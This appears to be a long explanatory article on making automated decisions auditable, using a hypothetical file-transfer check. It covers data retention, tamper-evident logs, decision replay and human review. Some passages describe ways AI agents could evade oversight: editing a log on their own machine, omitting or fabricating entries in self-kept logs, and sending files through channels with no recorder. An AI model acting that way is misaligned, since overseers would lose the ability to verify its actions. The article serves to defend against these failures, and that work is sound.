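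The GDPR also gives organisations some reasons to keep records. An organisation must be able to demonstrate that it complies, according to the ICO's *Documentation*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator. People can ask for a copy of the personal data held on them. Organisations must always carry out an impact assessment for systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to legal or similarly significant effects. A company that deleted all its records each night would minimise the data it held, but it would have trouble showing that it had treated people properly.

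Blocked requests need more care than the rest. The content score picks out files that look confidential, so a folder of blocked files holds the month's most sensitive-looking documents and would be worth more to a thief than a random sample of the company's traffic. Much of the data in them may concern patients or employees who have never heard of the company, and the falsely blocked files belong to people who did nothing wrong. Blocked messages stored by a chatbot need the same care, since some of them will describe illnesses or crimes.

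Minimisation can also remove data the company needs to test whether its check is fair. The ICO suggests documenting error rates for particular groups where relevant. To learn whether the check wrongly blocks files in Polish more often than files in English, the company needs to know each file's language. It can record a language code when it scores the file, so it doesn't need to keep the file for that comparison.

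### A retention plan for the file-transfer company

The plan below is for a hypothetical company that serves customers in the EU, gives them 60 days to appeal and answers appeals within ten days. The company wants two years of scores so that it can compare each month with the same month a year earlier. Another company could justify different retention periods.

| Data | Form | When deleted | Who may read it |
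|---|---|---|---|
| Scores, weights, threshold, versions, outcome, reason, release probability, language code | In full | After two years, leaving monthly counts | Analysts and auditors |
| Customer, agent, task, transfer and reviewer identifiers | Codes in the record; the key that links codes to identities in a separate store | Key after six months, or when a dispute ends if later | Reviewers, for an open case |
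| File hash | In full | After two years | Analysts and auditors |
| Receiving address | Keyed hash in the record; address stored with the file, if the company keeps one | Keyed hash after two years; address with the file | Analysts see only the keyed hash |
| Blocked files | In full, in a separate store | After 90 days, or when an appeal ends if later | The reviewer handling the case |
| Random sample of 200 allowed files a month | In full, in a separate store | Once a reviewer has judged them, and within 30 days | Reviewers assigned to the sample |
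| Changes to weights and threshold, with approvals | In full, with the approver's name | Two years after the last decision under that setting | Managers and auditors |

Pseudonymisation means replacing names with codes and keeping the key elsewhere. Staff who can open the customer list can look up who C-204 is, so the log needs a different code and a key that analysts can't reach. The code must stay the same across a customer's transfers so that analysts can see that one customer was blocked six times. Pseudonymised records remain personal data for a company that holds the key.

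A keyed hash of the receiving address mixes in a secret, so an attacker without the secret can't test guesses as they could with an ordinary hash. Analysts can still see when two transfers went to the same address.

For the transfer blocked on 14 May 2026, the company deletes the file on 12 August, since the appeal ended long before. On 14 November it deletes the key entry for customer C-204, but the record could still be linked to the customer because the delivery system may also hold a transfer at 10:32:07 on 14 May. The company also reduces the time in the record to the date and removes anything else that matches another system, such as the pointer to the stored file. It keeps the scores until 14 May 2028.

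Keeping the file hash for two years preserves some of the information that early deletion would lose. If a document turns up in a leak in March 2027, the company can hash it and look for a match among the transfers it allowed. A match would reveal a harmful transfer that the check missed and the scores it received, even though the company kept no copy of the document. The method fails if anyone has changed the document. Keeping the hash also means the records aren't anonymous, since a person who has the file can find the transfer.

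The plan's weakest point is the six-month limit on identities. If a customer brings a claim in January 2027, the company may no longer be able to tell which record is hers, and many countries allow years for such claims. The company could keep the key entries for its 1,000 monthly blocks longer than those for allowed transfers, because blocks cause most disputes. The right length depends on national time limits and on which logs a court could order the company to disclose. A claim or an official request should suspend deletion only for the cases it concerns.

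Under the ISO/IEC draft, as VDE summarises it, formal rules determine who can read, write or delete logs. Third parties get access only if they have permission and can guarantee secure storage and later deletion. If the supplier of the content model asks for blocked files to improve its product, the company should refuse unless the supplier can meet those conditions and the company has a legal basis for sharing the files. Staff who set the threshold shouldn't be able to delete records of its effects. The company should keep personal data in the separate stores, not the protected record, so that it can delete the data later without affecting the record's protection.

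The account-history score needs a deletion date too. It uses violations the company recorded earlier, so an old block can keep raising a customer's score after the company has deleted the record she would need to challenge it. The company should remove an overturned block from the history on the day of the reversal, and delete each of the other entries no later than the evidence for it.

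## Making later changes to the log detectable

The customer whose transfer the check blocked on 14 May might dispute the block in July. By then somebody at the file-transfer company could have raised the content score in the database from 0.82 to 0.92 and the decision score from 0.61 to 0.66, so that the block no longer looked marginal. The arithmetic would still be correct, and the record would show no sign of the change. A tamper-evident log lets somebody else detect such a change, though it can't prevent one.

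Most methods rely on cryptographic hashes, like the one the record already holds for each file. A hash has the same length however long the data are (32 bytes for the widely used SHA-256). Nobody knows a practical way to recover the data from its hash, or to find two different inputs with the same hash.

### From append-only storage to a hash chain

Append-only storage lets users add records but not change or remove them. In an ordinary database this is only a permission, so an administrator can switch it off, edit a record and switch it on again, and a reader will find nothing wrong. Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, point out that no cryptographic method can prevent someone from deleting log entries. Preventing deletion requires physical media such as write-once discs or paper printouts, and even then someone could replace a disc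 with a new one that has different contents.

A hash chain makes many such changes visible. The hash stored with each record depends on that record and on the hash before it:

h(i) = H(record(i), h(i−1))

H is the hash function and h(0) is a fixed starting value. Here are three consecutive records, with invented hashes shortened to four characters. The last column shows the hashes a reader would calculate if somebody changed the score in the second record.

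| Record | Contents | Stored hash | Hash recalculated after 0.61 becomes 0.66 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T-7730, score 0.34, allowed | 3fa1 | 3fa1 |
| 2 | T-7731, score 0.61, blocked | 9c07 | 51d8 |
| 3 | T-7732, score 0.12, allowed | b2e4 | e06b |

If someone changes only the score, record 2 no longer matches its stored hash. Replacing that hash, 9c07, with 51d8 fixes record 2 but breaks record 3, whose hash depends on 9c07. Removing record 2 or swapping it with a neighbour also breaks record 3. The verification tool in *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that authorises the actions of AI agents, reports which kind of break it found first: a gap in the numbering, a wrong predecessor or a record that doesn't match its own hash.

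The culprit can also replace b2e4 with e06b, and then every check passes. Rewriting 100,000 records takes longer but is no harder. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) reports that writing and chaining one record of an agent's actions took about 48 microseconds. At that speed, a computer could rewrite the company's whole month of records in about five seconds. The chain therefore offers no protection against an operator who holds all of it, unless someone else has kept a copy of one of the later hashes.

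Cutting off the end of the log is easier still. If someone deletes record 3, the first two records still form a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a system that screens the design of genetic sequences for biological risks, acknowledges this weakness in its own log. A shortened log looks like a log with fewer events, so a verifier needs the latest hash and the number of entries from a source outside the log. The system can also mix a secret key into the chain, which stops people who can write to the database but don't have the key, though not an administrator who has both the key and write access.

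### Proving one record with a Merkle tree

To prove to the blocked customer that her record is in the chain, the company would have to give her every later record too, because she needs them to recalculate the hashes up to the latest one. That could be tens of thousands of records about other people.

A Merkle tree avoids this. The company hashes each of the month's 100,000 records, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats the pairing and hashing until one hash, the root, remains. Changing any record changes the root. To check her record, the customer hashes it, combines the result with the hash of its neighbour, combines that result with the neighbouring hash one level up, and so on until she reaches the root. Sixteen levels of pairing can hold at most 65,536 records and 17 can hold 131,072, so she needs 17 neighbouring hashes. Each hash is 32 bytes, so the proof takes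 544 bytes, and it contains nobody else's record.

Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, built a version of this tree for logs that keep growing. For a log of 80 million events, they estimate that a hash chain might need 800 MB of data to prove that one event was present. Their prototype needed 3 KB. An auditor can also use the tree to check that a later root covers the same early records as an earlier root. For example, an auditor who saved the root for 14 May can check on 31 May that nobody has changed the records from the first half of the month, without downloading them.

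Checking a record against the tree takes little computation, but the company can still change a record and rebuild the tree with a new root. All new proofs will then match the new root, so the customer will notice only if she, or someone she can ask, kept the old root.

### Signatures and disposable keys

A digital signature lets a reader check who produced a record. The company signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. This detects changes by people who don't have the private key, such as a cloud provider that stores the log. It doesn't detect changes by the company, which can sign an altered record with the same key. Signing each record separately also fails to detect deletions, because the remaining signatures are still valid. The company should therefore sign the latest hash or the root.

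An alternative that takes less computation is a message authentication code, a tag that software calculates from the record and a secret key. Anyone who checks the tag needs the same key and could use it to forge tags. The public-key version of *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) avoids this by separating the ability to create a log from the ability to verify it, so the company could let outsiders check its log without enabling them to forge entries.

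Nian and colleagues grade evidence integrity on four levels: no protection, append-only, hash-chained and signed. None of these levels requires anyone outside the company to hold a hash. The company is the party most likely to want to change its log, and it may still be able to quickly rewrite and re-sign a log graded at the top level.

An intruder who steals the signing key should not be able to forge records made before the break-in. Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee named this goal forward integrity in 1997. Bellare and Yee (2001) set out authentication schemes with this property and apply them to access logs. The basic method is to use each key once, derive the next key by hashing it, and erase the old one. An intruder who steals the noon key can calculate all later keys, but would have to reverse the hash to get the key for 10:32.

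In Schneier and Kelsey's design, the machine that keeps the log shares its first key with a trusted machine elsewhere. For each entry, it encrypts the data, extends a hash chain over the encrypted text, tags the new hash with the current key, and then replaces that key. An intruder can delete old entries but can't create replacements, and the trusted machine will detect the loss when it next receives the log. A final entry marks a normal end, so the intruder can't cut the log short and present it as complete.

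Entries written after the break-in have no protection, because the intruder then controls what the machine writes. The trusted machine can also forge any entry, since it holds the first key and can derive the rest. If the company owns both machines, forward integrity protects it against intruders but doesn't help a customer detect forgery by the company.

An attacker can also alter a record between the event and the moment the record becomes protected. *Faster Yet Safer*, by Hoang, Wu and Yuan, describes such an attack on Linux logging systems, which Paccagnella and colleagues had published. Linux puts log messages in a queue before the logging software protects them. An attacker causes a burst of events to lengthen the queue, gains control of the machine, and edits the evidence while it is still in the queue. All the existing systems were vulnerable except the one that Paccagnella and colleagues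 built in response, which protects each message before it enters the queue. The file-transfer check should likewise wait for confirmation that its record is in the chain before it releases a file.

### Checkpoints outside the company

A checkpoint is the latest hash or root, with the number of records it covers. If the company sends one to an outside party every night, records that are changed later will no longer match the checkpoints that cover them. The outside party learns almost nothing about the customers, because a checkpoint contains no records.

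The receiver could be an auditor or a large customer. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) lists other options, including public blockchains and timestamping services, which issue a signed token showing that a hash existed at a certain time. It also warns that if the operator runs an append-only log, readers still have to trust the operator. Schneier and Kelsey suggest that machines record each other's latest hashes in their own logs, so that anyone rewriting one log would need to change the others too. The company could do this with a few of its business customers.

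The best-known working example is Certificate Transparency, a system for the certificates that browsers use to confirm a website's identity. *Right to History* (2026) explains that the system records these certificates in public logs built as Merkle trees. Anyone can request proof that a log contains a given certificate and that it hasn't split into two versions.

That second proof matters because an operator can keep two logs. For May, the company might record all 1,000 blocks in one log and use it to answer blocked customers. It might then give a regulator a second log in which 300 embarrassing blocks appear as ordinary allowed transfers. Both logs would have valid chains, signatures and roots, so the customers and the regulator could detect the difference only by comparing checkpoints for the same day. Crosby and Wallach therefore have everyone who adds an event pass the resulting checkpoint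 to auditors, who exchange what they receive. Alternatively, the operator can publish each checkpoint where all readers see the same one. At least one auditor has to be honest, and somebody has to do the checking, or tampering can go undetected.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested which layers detect which kinds of tampering. They made each kind of change at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events and counted how often their verifier detected it. A fork here means a second version of the log that splits off from the first.

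| Change | Hash chain only | Chain and Merkle tree | With outside checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Delete | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Reorder | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Fork | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The chain missed only one edit and one deletion, both at the last event. Each event stores the hash of the one before it, so no later event stores the last event's hash. The tree makes changes to the last event detectable because the system has already saved a hash of every event in the batch.

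The first two rows look more reassuring than they should because the edits left the later hashes unchanged, as a clumsy intruder would. An operator who recalculated those hashes would produce a second, consistent history. That case belongs in the last row, where only the outside checkpoint helps. Bindschaedler and colleagues also note that detecting a log cut short after a break-in requires a copy on another machine.

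Records written since the last checkpoint can still be changed without detection. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which describes a gate for robot actions, suggests a checkpoint after every privileged action in high-risk use and one at the end of each mission in a low-risk simulator. The file-transfer company makes a decision about every 27 seconds, so a nightly checkpoint would leave up to about 3,200 decisions unprotected. A checkpoint every 100 records would limit this to about 45 minutes of decisions. The company could still delay a checkpoint while it altered records, so the receiver should know when each one is due and ask about any that are late.

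Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that sending checkpoints to a public blockchain every 100 events would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events (one month of the company's decisions) on a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Both figures combine measured network use with assumed fees and an assumed exchange rate. With a blockchain, the parties to a dispute don't need to have agreed beforehand on whom to trust. Bindschaedler and colleagues didn't test a timestamping service or signed checkpoints, which they accept may be cheaper and simpler if the parties have already agreed on an auditor. The company can name an auditor in its customer contracts, so it probably doesn't need a blockchain.

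### What the protection costs

The 8.3 milliseconds that Nian and colleagues cite is a poor guide to how long protecting a log takes, because it covers a whole safety check. It is the median of 1,000 consecutive calls to Aegis, a tool by Yuan and colleagues (2026) that checks an agent's actions before they run. One call in 20 took more than 14.7 milliseconds and one in 100 took more than 23.1. These times include extracting the text, sending it to a server and back, classifying it and applying the policy. Hashing and signing probably account for a small part.

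Bindschaedler and colleagues isolate the logging overhead better. Their full system took a median of 47.6 microseconds per event, about 27 more than the 20.3 that plain logging took on the same machine, although they describe the full 47.6 as added time. The slowest 1% of events took around 30 milliseconds or more, because every hundredth event makes the system build a tree and sign a checkpoint. A production system could do most of that in the background. Each record took 512 bytes instead of 272, which for the company comes to about 51 MB a month. The main tests used artificial workloads on a single computer, but a replay of 38 events from real coding agents showed the same pattern.

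The cryptography can be much faster. Hoang and colleagues protected a 256-byte log message in 205 nanoseconds with software designed for short messages, so speed is no reason for the company to leave its log unprotected. Managing the keys and finding an outsider who will actually compare the checkpoints will take more effort than the computing.

### Erasing personal data without breaking the chain

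Under the retention plan, the company must remove the exact time and the pointer to the stored file from the blocked transfer's record on 14 November. In a hash chain, this deletion would look the same as tampering, so the company has to prepare for it when it first writes the record.

One way is to put a salted commitment in the chain instead of the data. For each value that it will later erase, the company generates a long random number, the salt, and calculates:

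commitment = H(salt, value)

The chained record contains only the commitment. The company stores the value and the salt separately and can show them to an auditor, who recalculates the commitment to confirm the value. To erase the value, the company deletes it and the salt. The commitment stays in the record, so every hash in the chain still matches.

Without the salt, someone could guess a time from its hash as easily as they could guess an email address, since a day has only 86,400 seconds to try. Each value also needs a different salt, or someone who learned the salt from one record could use it to test guesses about others.

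The other way is to encrypt the data, chain the encrypted text, and destroy the key when the retention period ends. *aiAuthZ* uses a variant in which the chain covers a hash of the content and the decision, but not the encrypted text, so the system can clear that text without breaking the chain. The system also records the erasure, so an auditor can tell that the operator removed something under the retention rule, and when.

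Destroying a key erases data only if nobody can recover the key. *Agent Flight Recorder* describes a system that derives a separate key for each event from a key for the whole batch. Deleting an event's key erases nothing, because anyone with the batch key can calculate it again, so Bindschaedler and colleagues say that the operator must destroy or replace the batch key. But their formula derives the batch key from a master secret and the batch's identifier, so anyone who keeps the master secret can recalculate the batch key too. If the company will have to erase data one customer at a time, it would do better to generate independent random keys and make sure that no backup keeps a copy of them.

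Either way, erasing the data also destroys evidence. After 14 November the company can still prove that its log contains a transfer blocked on 14 May with a score of 0.61 against a threshold of 0.60, but it can't prove the exact time or, once the customer's identity is gone, whose transfer it was. If a customer then claims that the record is hers, the company can't use the log to refute her. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that destroying keys satisfies the GDPR, because compliance also depends on what else in the record could identify someone.

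The company can limit the loss by giving the customer a receipt after the block. The receipt would hold her record, the values and salts behind its commitments, and the 17 hashes that connect the record to a root held outside the company. If she brings a claim in January 2027, after the company has erased its copy, she can still prove which record is hers if she has kept the receipt, but many people won't have.

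After two years, the plan requires the company to delete the scores as well. The company can delete a whole month of records and keep that month's root and last hash, so the chain for later months still has a valid starting point. Crosby and Wallach's tree allows more selective deletion, because an operator can delete old events under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted no others.

### Who can write to the log

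An AI agent that can run commands on a machine may be able to edit a log stored there, and so may anyone who takes control of the agent. The file-transfer check may also be able to edit a log on its own machine, although the log is supposed to reveal the check's faults. The company should run the log as a separate service on another machine, under different administrators. The check can add records but can't change or delete them, and the service numbers each record and signs it with a key that the check never has. *aiAuthZ* keeps its log and policies off the agent's machine for this reason.

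Write protection doesn't ensure that records are accurate or complete. If the content model returns 0.28 and a bug in the check writes 0.82, the log will preserve 0.82. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) reports an experiment with a hash chain over the log that an agent's own software kept about itself. The chain flagged none of the 28 omissions and fabrications that researchers introduced, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. The sample is small and the paper is a preprint, but the limitation doesn't depend on this experiment, because an event that never enters the log leaves every hash, signature and checkpoint valid.

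*HANSARD* (2026) proposes a design that makes some omissions detectable. Separate recorders sit at the points an agent must pass through to act, such as calling a tool or sending a message to another agent. They number every event on each channel, so a missing event leaves a gap in the numbers. The agent can't control the recorders or read their signing keys. But the method only covers channels that have a recorder, so an agent that sends a file another way leaves no gap.

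The file-transfer company could apply the same idea by numbering each request when it arrives, before the check scores it. Every night, it could then compare three independent counts: requests received, decisions logged and files delivered. If the delivery system sent 99,050 files in a month and the log contains 99,000 allowed transfers, at least 50 files went out without a recorded approval, even if every hash matches. This comparison wouldn't reveal a false score. To find one, somebody would have to run the content model again on the stored file.

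## Establishing what a record proves about a decision

Suppose that in July the customer asks the company to compensate her for the two days her file was delayed, and the company responds with its record of transfer T-7731. The company might offer that record as proof of seven claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What the company has for T-7731 |
|---|---|---|
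| The record existed by a given time | A hash covering it that an outsider held by then | The checkpoint from the night of 14 May |
| Nobody has altered it since | A match with that hash | A match |
| No record is missing | Unbroken numbering and an independent list of requests | Numbers and nightly counts from its own machines |
| Content model 4.2 produced the 0.82 | The same file, run through the same model | The file until 12 August; the model, if somebody kept a copy |
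| The score caused the block | Signs that nothing else would have stopped the file | Score, threshold, reason and rule version |
| A person reviewed the block | Evidence of what the reviewer saw and did | Name, time and grounds for the reversal on 16 May |
| The block was right | Facts about the customer's right to send the data | A reviewer's opinion that it was wrong |

All the other claims could be true even if the block was wrong. To determine whether the block was right, someone has to open the file and find out whose data it contains and what the customer had agreed with them. The company can do this for a single disputed transfer, as long as it still has the file.

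The hash chain and the outside checkpoint make alteration detectable, but they don't establish the exact time of the record. The time "10:32:07 UTC" comes from the company's own clock, and the auditor who received the checkpoint can confirm only that the record existed by that night. Checkpoints are more useful for showing that one event came before another. If a checkpoint from April covers the approval of the 0.60 threshold, the company can't have invented the approval after the customer complained.

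### Finding missing records

A gap in the log's numbering doesn't prove that somebody deleted a record, because many databases don't reuse a number after a write fails. The company should therefore record each skipped number and the reason for it. Any gap without such a record then needs an explanation.

The company's nightly comparison of requests, decisions and deliveries can also miss errors if it compares only totals. If a fault drops one record and writes another twice, 100,000 requests still match 100,000 records. Comparing the identifiers catches both errors. The company should also count each request under the day it arrived, or transfers in progress at midnight will look like missing records on one day and extra records on the next.

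All these counts come from the company's own machines. An auditor could get independent evidence from customers who keep their own lists of the transfers they requested. Suppose the auditor picks 1,000 requests at random from these lists and finds all of them in the log. If 0.3% of records were missing, the chance of this result would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if these customers are typical, the auditor can be fairly confident that fewer than about 300 of the month's 100,000 records are missing. But if 50 were missing, the auditor would still find all 1,000 requests in the log about 61% of the time.

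An auditor who suspects that the company has hidden blocks should sample blocks from customers, who know which of their transfers failed, and check them against the log. If 300 of the month's 1,000 blocks were missing from the log, a random sample of ten blocks would include at least one of them more than 97% of the time.

### Running the decision again

The cheapest replay repeats the weighted sum from the numbers in the record. This would catch an arithmetic error or a clumsy edit, but it takes the 0.82 on trust. A full replay starts from the file:

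1. Hash the stored file and compare the result with the hash in the record.
2. Load content model 4.2, destination model 2.0 and rules 17, and confirm that they are the copies the company released under those numbers.
3. Restore the other inputs as they stood on 14 May, including the customer's account history.
4. Run the models, compare each component score with the recorded one, and apply the weights, rules and threshold.

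If version 4.2 reproduces the content score of 0.82 for this file, the company still hasn't shown that version 4.2 was running that morning, since another version might give the same score. Replaying a few hundred other transfers from the same day would help. If version 4.2 reproduces all of their scores and its predecessor reproduces only some, version 4.2 is by far the better explanation.

Replay often fails because the original model or its inputs have changed or are no longer available. An outside supplier may retire a model or change it without changing its name. After 12 August the company no longer has the file and would have to ask the customer for her copy. If the destination model looked up the receiving address in an outside service, the result may have changed since May, so the record needs to include the original result.

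Tallam reports that reconstruction succeeded in every trial of a reference implementation of his design. That implementation covers only the core of a policy engine, and he leaves a full test with live agents to later work. Reconstructing decisions is harder when a language model produces the score.

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same file can get a different score on each run. Turning the randomness off helps but may not be enough. Computers round as they add, so the order of the additions can change the result. In the most common number format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server that processes many requests together may add the same numbers in a different order depending on how busy it is. When two candidate words are almost tied, a difference that small can change which one the model chooses, and everything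 it writes afterwards builds on that word.

With a model like that, the company should replay the decision many times and look at the spread. The destination and account-history scores contribute 0.20, so the check blocks this file whenever the content score is at least 0.80. Suppose the content score reaches 0.80 in 64 of 100 replays. The recorded 0.82 is then believable, but the block was partly luck, because about one run in three would have let the file through. The customer would have good reason to want that rate, and nobody can get it from the record alone.

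Replay is also unnecessary for some purposes. If the supplier signs each response, together with the model version and a hash of the input, the company can prove what the supplier returned long after the model is no longer available.

### From the score to the block

The record gives the reason for the block as "score reached threshold; no fixed rule applied". The check wrote that reason itself, so some confirmation would be useful. One source is the rest of the month's log, in which the check allowed every transfer that scored below 0.60 and blocked every transfer that scored 0.60 or higher. A single transfer that scored 0.65 and went through would show that something besides the score was affecting decisions.

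For the disputed transfer, the company can repeat the decision on a test system with the content score lowered to 0.79. If the test system allows the file, the original score caused the block. If it still blocks the file, something else, such as a fixed rule against the receiving address, would have stopped it anyway, and the customer's delay would have been the same. The company should also check the delivery system's records for 14 May, because a delivery fault could have held up the file even if the check had allowed it.

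### Recovering responsibility without a log

Sometimes an auditor has no log at all, because people have copied an agent's text into an email or a support ticket without the records of how the agent produced it. *Auditable Agents*, by Nian and colleagues, describes hidden signals meant for recovering missing agent names in these cases.

The method has to be in place before anything goes wrong. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, gave each agent a secret key that slightly shifts its choice of words. Before the agent picks each token (a word or part of a word), software uses the key and the preceding tokens to shuffle the vocabulary. It then makes tokens at some positions in the shuffled list slightly likelier and others slightly less likely. An auditor with all the keys can repeat the shuffling and give each token j a score xⱼ(a) for each agent a, which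 tends to be higher if that agent wrote the token. One token reveals almost nothing, so the auditor averages over a window of w tokens that starts at position t:

f(t, a) = (xₜ(a) + xₜ₊₁(a) + … + xₜ₊w₋₁(a)) / w

The agent with the highest average is the most likely author of that stretch. To find where one agent's text ends and another's begins, the auditor looks for lasting changes in the leading agent's margin over the runner-up.

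With four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. Language models guessing from the text alone got at most 32% right. The better of two earlier watermarking methods, which also hide signals in word choice, scored only 2 to 7 percentage points below the new method in every setting.

A harder test used transcripts of failed tasks, each labeled with the agent responsible. The table shows how often three automated searches identified that agent.

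| Search method | Full transcript | Agent names removed | Names removed, hidden signals present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole transcript at once | 54.3% | 4.2% | 24.5% |
| Step by step | 35.2% | 0% | 21.5% |
| Repeated halving | 44.1% | 0% | 22.0% |

The 22% to 24% that Nian and colleagues cite is therefore a share of failures, not of the text. A complete record of who did what can still leave the cause of a failure unclear. Even on full transcripts with every name in place, the best search identified the right agent in only 54% of failures, and none found the decisive step more than 26% of the time.

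*When Only the Final Text Survives* assumes that all agents are honest and use the method, and that the auditor holds their keys. Heavy rewriting weakens the signal, and the experiments don't cover attackers who try to remove or forge it. Nian and colleagues also acknowledge that recovered text can't show whether an agent followed a policy and can't repair a tampered log. For the file-transfer company, the method might show which agent wrote the message that accompanied a file. It wouldn't help with the score of 0.61, because the check leaves no text to examine.

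### What a recorded review is worth

The reviewer who released the customer's file on 16 May must at least have made a choice, since doing nothing would have left the block in place. An approval or confirmation is weaker evidence of a choice, because a person can click through without considering the case.

In August 2026, Anthropic published a study comparing how often people and an automatic check block dangerous commands. A research vendor paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study with Claude Code, which can ask people for permission before it runs a command. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. None of the dangerous commands ran. The testers blocked 143 of them (13.6%), while Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 (89%). Testers blocked only six commands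 that the check allowed, so using both would have raised the total from 937 to 943. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

Testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own projects at risk. People guarding their own files might be more careful. The testers also knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Anthropic also developed the automatic check and published the results to explain why it was making the check the default, so an independent replication would be useful.

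In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That figure proves little by itself, since most of the commands are probably harmless and deserve approval. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they don't simply approve everything.

The two approval rates give a rough idea of how much an approval indicates about whether a command is dangerous. If reviewers approve 97% of harmless commands and, like the testers, 86.4% of dangerous ones, an approval multiplies the odds that a command is dangerous by 0.864 / 0.97, or about 0.89. If 1% of commands are dangerous before review, then about 0.9% of the approved ones are dangerous. The exact figure is unreliable because the rates come from different groups of people, but a record marked "approved by a person" should hardly change an auditor's estimate of how likely the command was to be dangerous.

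Recorded times can also undermine a claim that someone reviewed a decision. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, a US health insurer, had rejected more than 300,000 payment claims in two months. According to internal documents, they spent an average of about 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the process sped up payment for common, inexpensive procedures and didn't deny anyone care because it took place after treatment. Neither point shows that a doctor considered each patient's case. But if the doctors only had to confirm that a billing code didn't match an approved list, their task may not have included reading the patient's file. Patients sued, and in March 2025 a federal judge in California, ruling only on whether the allegations were sufficient, dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed.

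A short review time is better evidence than a long one. Nobody reads a medical file in 1.2 seconds, but a case that stayed open for 20 minutes may have been left open while the reviewer was away. The file-transfer company should record what the reviewer saw and how many cases the reviewer had already handled in that session.

The company could also borrow the method of Anthropic's study by adding 50 blocked files that it knows to be harmless to the reviewers' queue each month. If reviewers release 45 of them, their decision to uphold another block is meaningful evidence that the block was correct. If they release only seven, "upheld on review" adds very little evidence beyond the original score.

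### When courts presume that the computer was right

The British Post Office cases show the harm that can follow when courts accept computer records without such evidence. The Post Office's accounting software, Horizon, sometimes reported shortfalls in branch accounts that its own faults had caused. The Post Office accused the subpostmasters who ran the branches of losing or stealing the money, and courts convicted more than 900 people in cases connected with Horizon. Journalists first exposed the problem in 2009. According to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*, the Post Office later spent more than £100 million of public money trying to stop subpostmasters from proving that Horizon was to blame.

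The law made it harder for subpostmasters to challenge Horizon's records. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales had to show that a computer had been working properly before they could rely on its records. Parliament repealed that requirement, and courts went back to presuming that a computer was working unless somebody produced evidence that it wasn't. Subpostmasters needed Horizon's error records to produce that evidence, but the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, controlled them. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice called for evidence on whether to change the presumption, which still applied then.

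A tamper-evident log would have preserved Horizon's false shortfalls just as it would real ones, so it wouldn't have solved this. The subpostmasters needed records of known faults and a way to test the calculation, and a blocked customer who doubts the 0.82 score needs the same.

US federal rules separate authenticity from reliability more clearly. Rule 902(13) lets a qualified person certify in writing that a record came from an electronic process that produces accurate results, so nobody has to testify in court just to introduce it. Rule 902(14) does the same for data copied from a device or file, typically by showing that the hashes of the copy and the original match. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to these rules, notes that a certificate under Rule 902(13) covers authenticity and that the other side can still object that the information is unreliable.

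The committee sees a gap in the rules when a party offers an AI system's conclusion without an expert. Rule 702 requires expert witnesses to show that they used reliable methods, but it isn't clear that the same test applies to a printout or to a witness who only operated the system. Proposed Rule 707 would apply that test in these cases. The committee's revised draft of May 2026 would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The accompanying note would have courts consider what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output.

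Commentators disagree about whether the rule is needed. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties already present AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. According to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, objected that the original draft could cover location data and surveillance footage that courts routinely admit. Others feared that the cost of experts would favour the richer side.

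Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. In May 2026, the committee decided not to put the revised draft out for comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that speakers at expert panels on 15 October struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's wider AI project.

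If the customer's dispute reached a US federal court, the evidence the company needed would depend on what it wanted the record to prove. A certificate might be enough to authenticate a record that the check blocked the transfer with a score of 0.61. If the company instead offered the content score of 0.82 to prove that the file was confidential, it would be using the model in place of an expert who had read the file. Under the revised draft of Rule 707, it would ordinarily need someone who could explain why that score was reliable.

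## Checking scores against outcomes and setting the threshold

To defend the check, an expert would have to show how often transfers with a given score turn out to be harmful. We assume for now that the company learns whether each of the month's 100,000 transfers was harmful, including the 1,000 it blocked. No real company learns this much, so we will have to drop the assumption later.

Scores are calibrated if, among the cases that score p, a share p is harmful:

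P(harmful | score = p) = p, for every p

Of 100 transfers that scored 0.65, about 65 would then be harmful. The company finds something else:

| Decision score | Transfers | Average score | Harmful | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 98,000 | 0.05 | 118 | 0.12% |
| 0.5 to just under 0.6 | 1,000 | 0.54 | 80 | 8% |
| 0.6 to just under 0.7 | 500 | 0.64 | 200 | 40% |
| 0.7 to just under 0.8 | 300 | 0.74 | 210 | 70% |
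| 0.8 or more | 200 | 0.86 | 190 | 95% |

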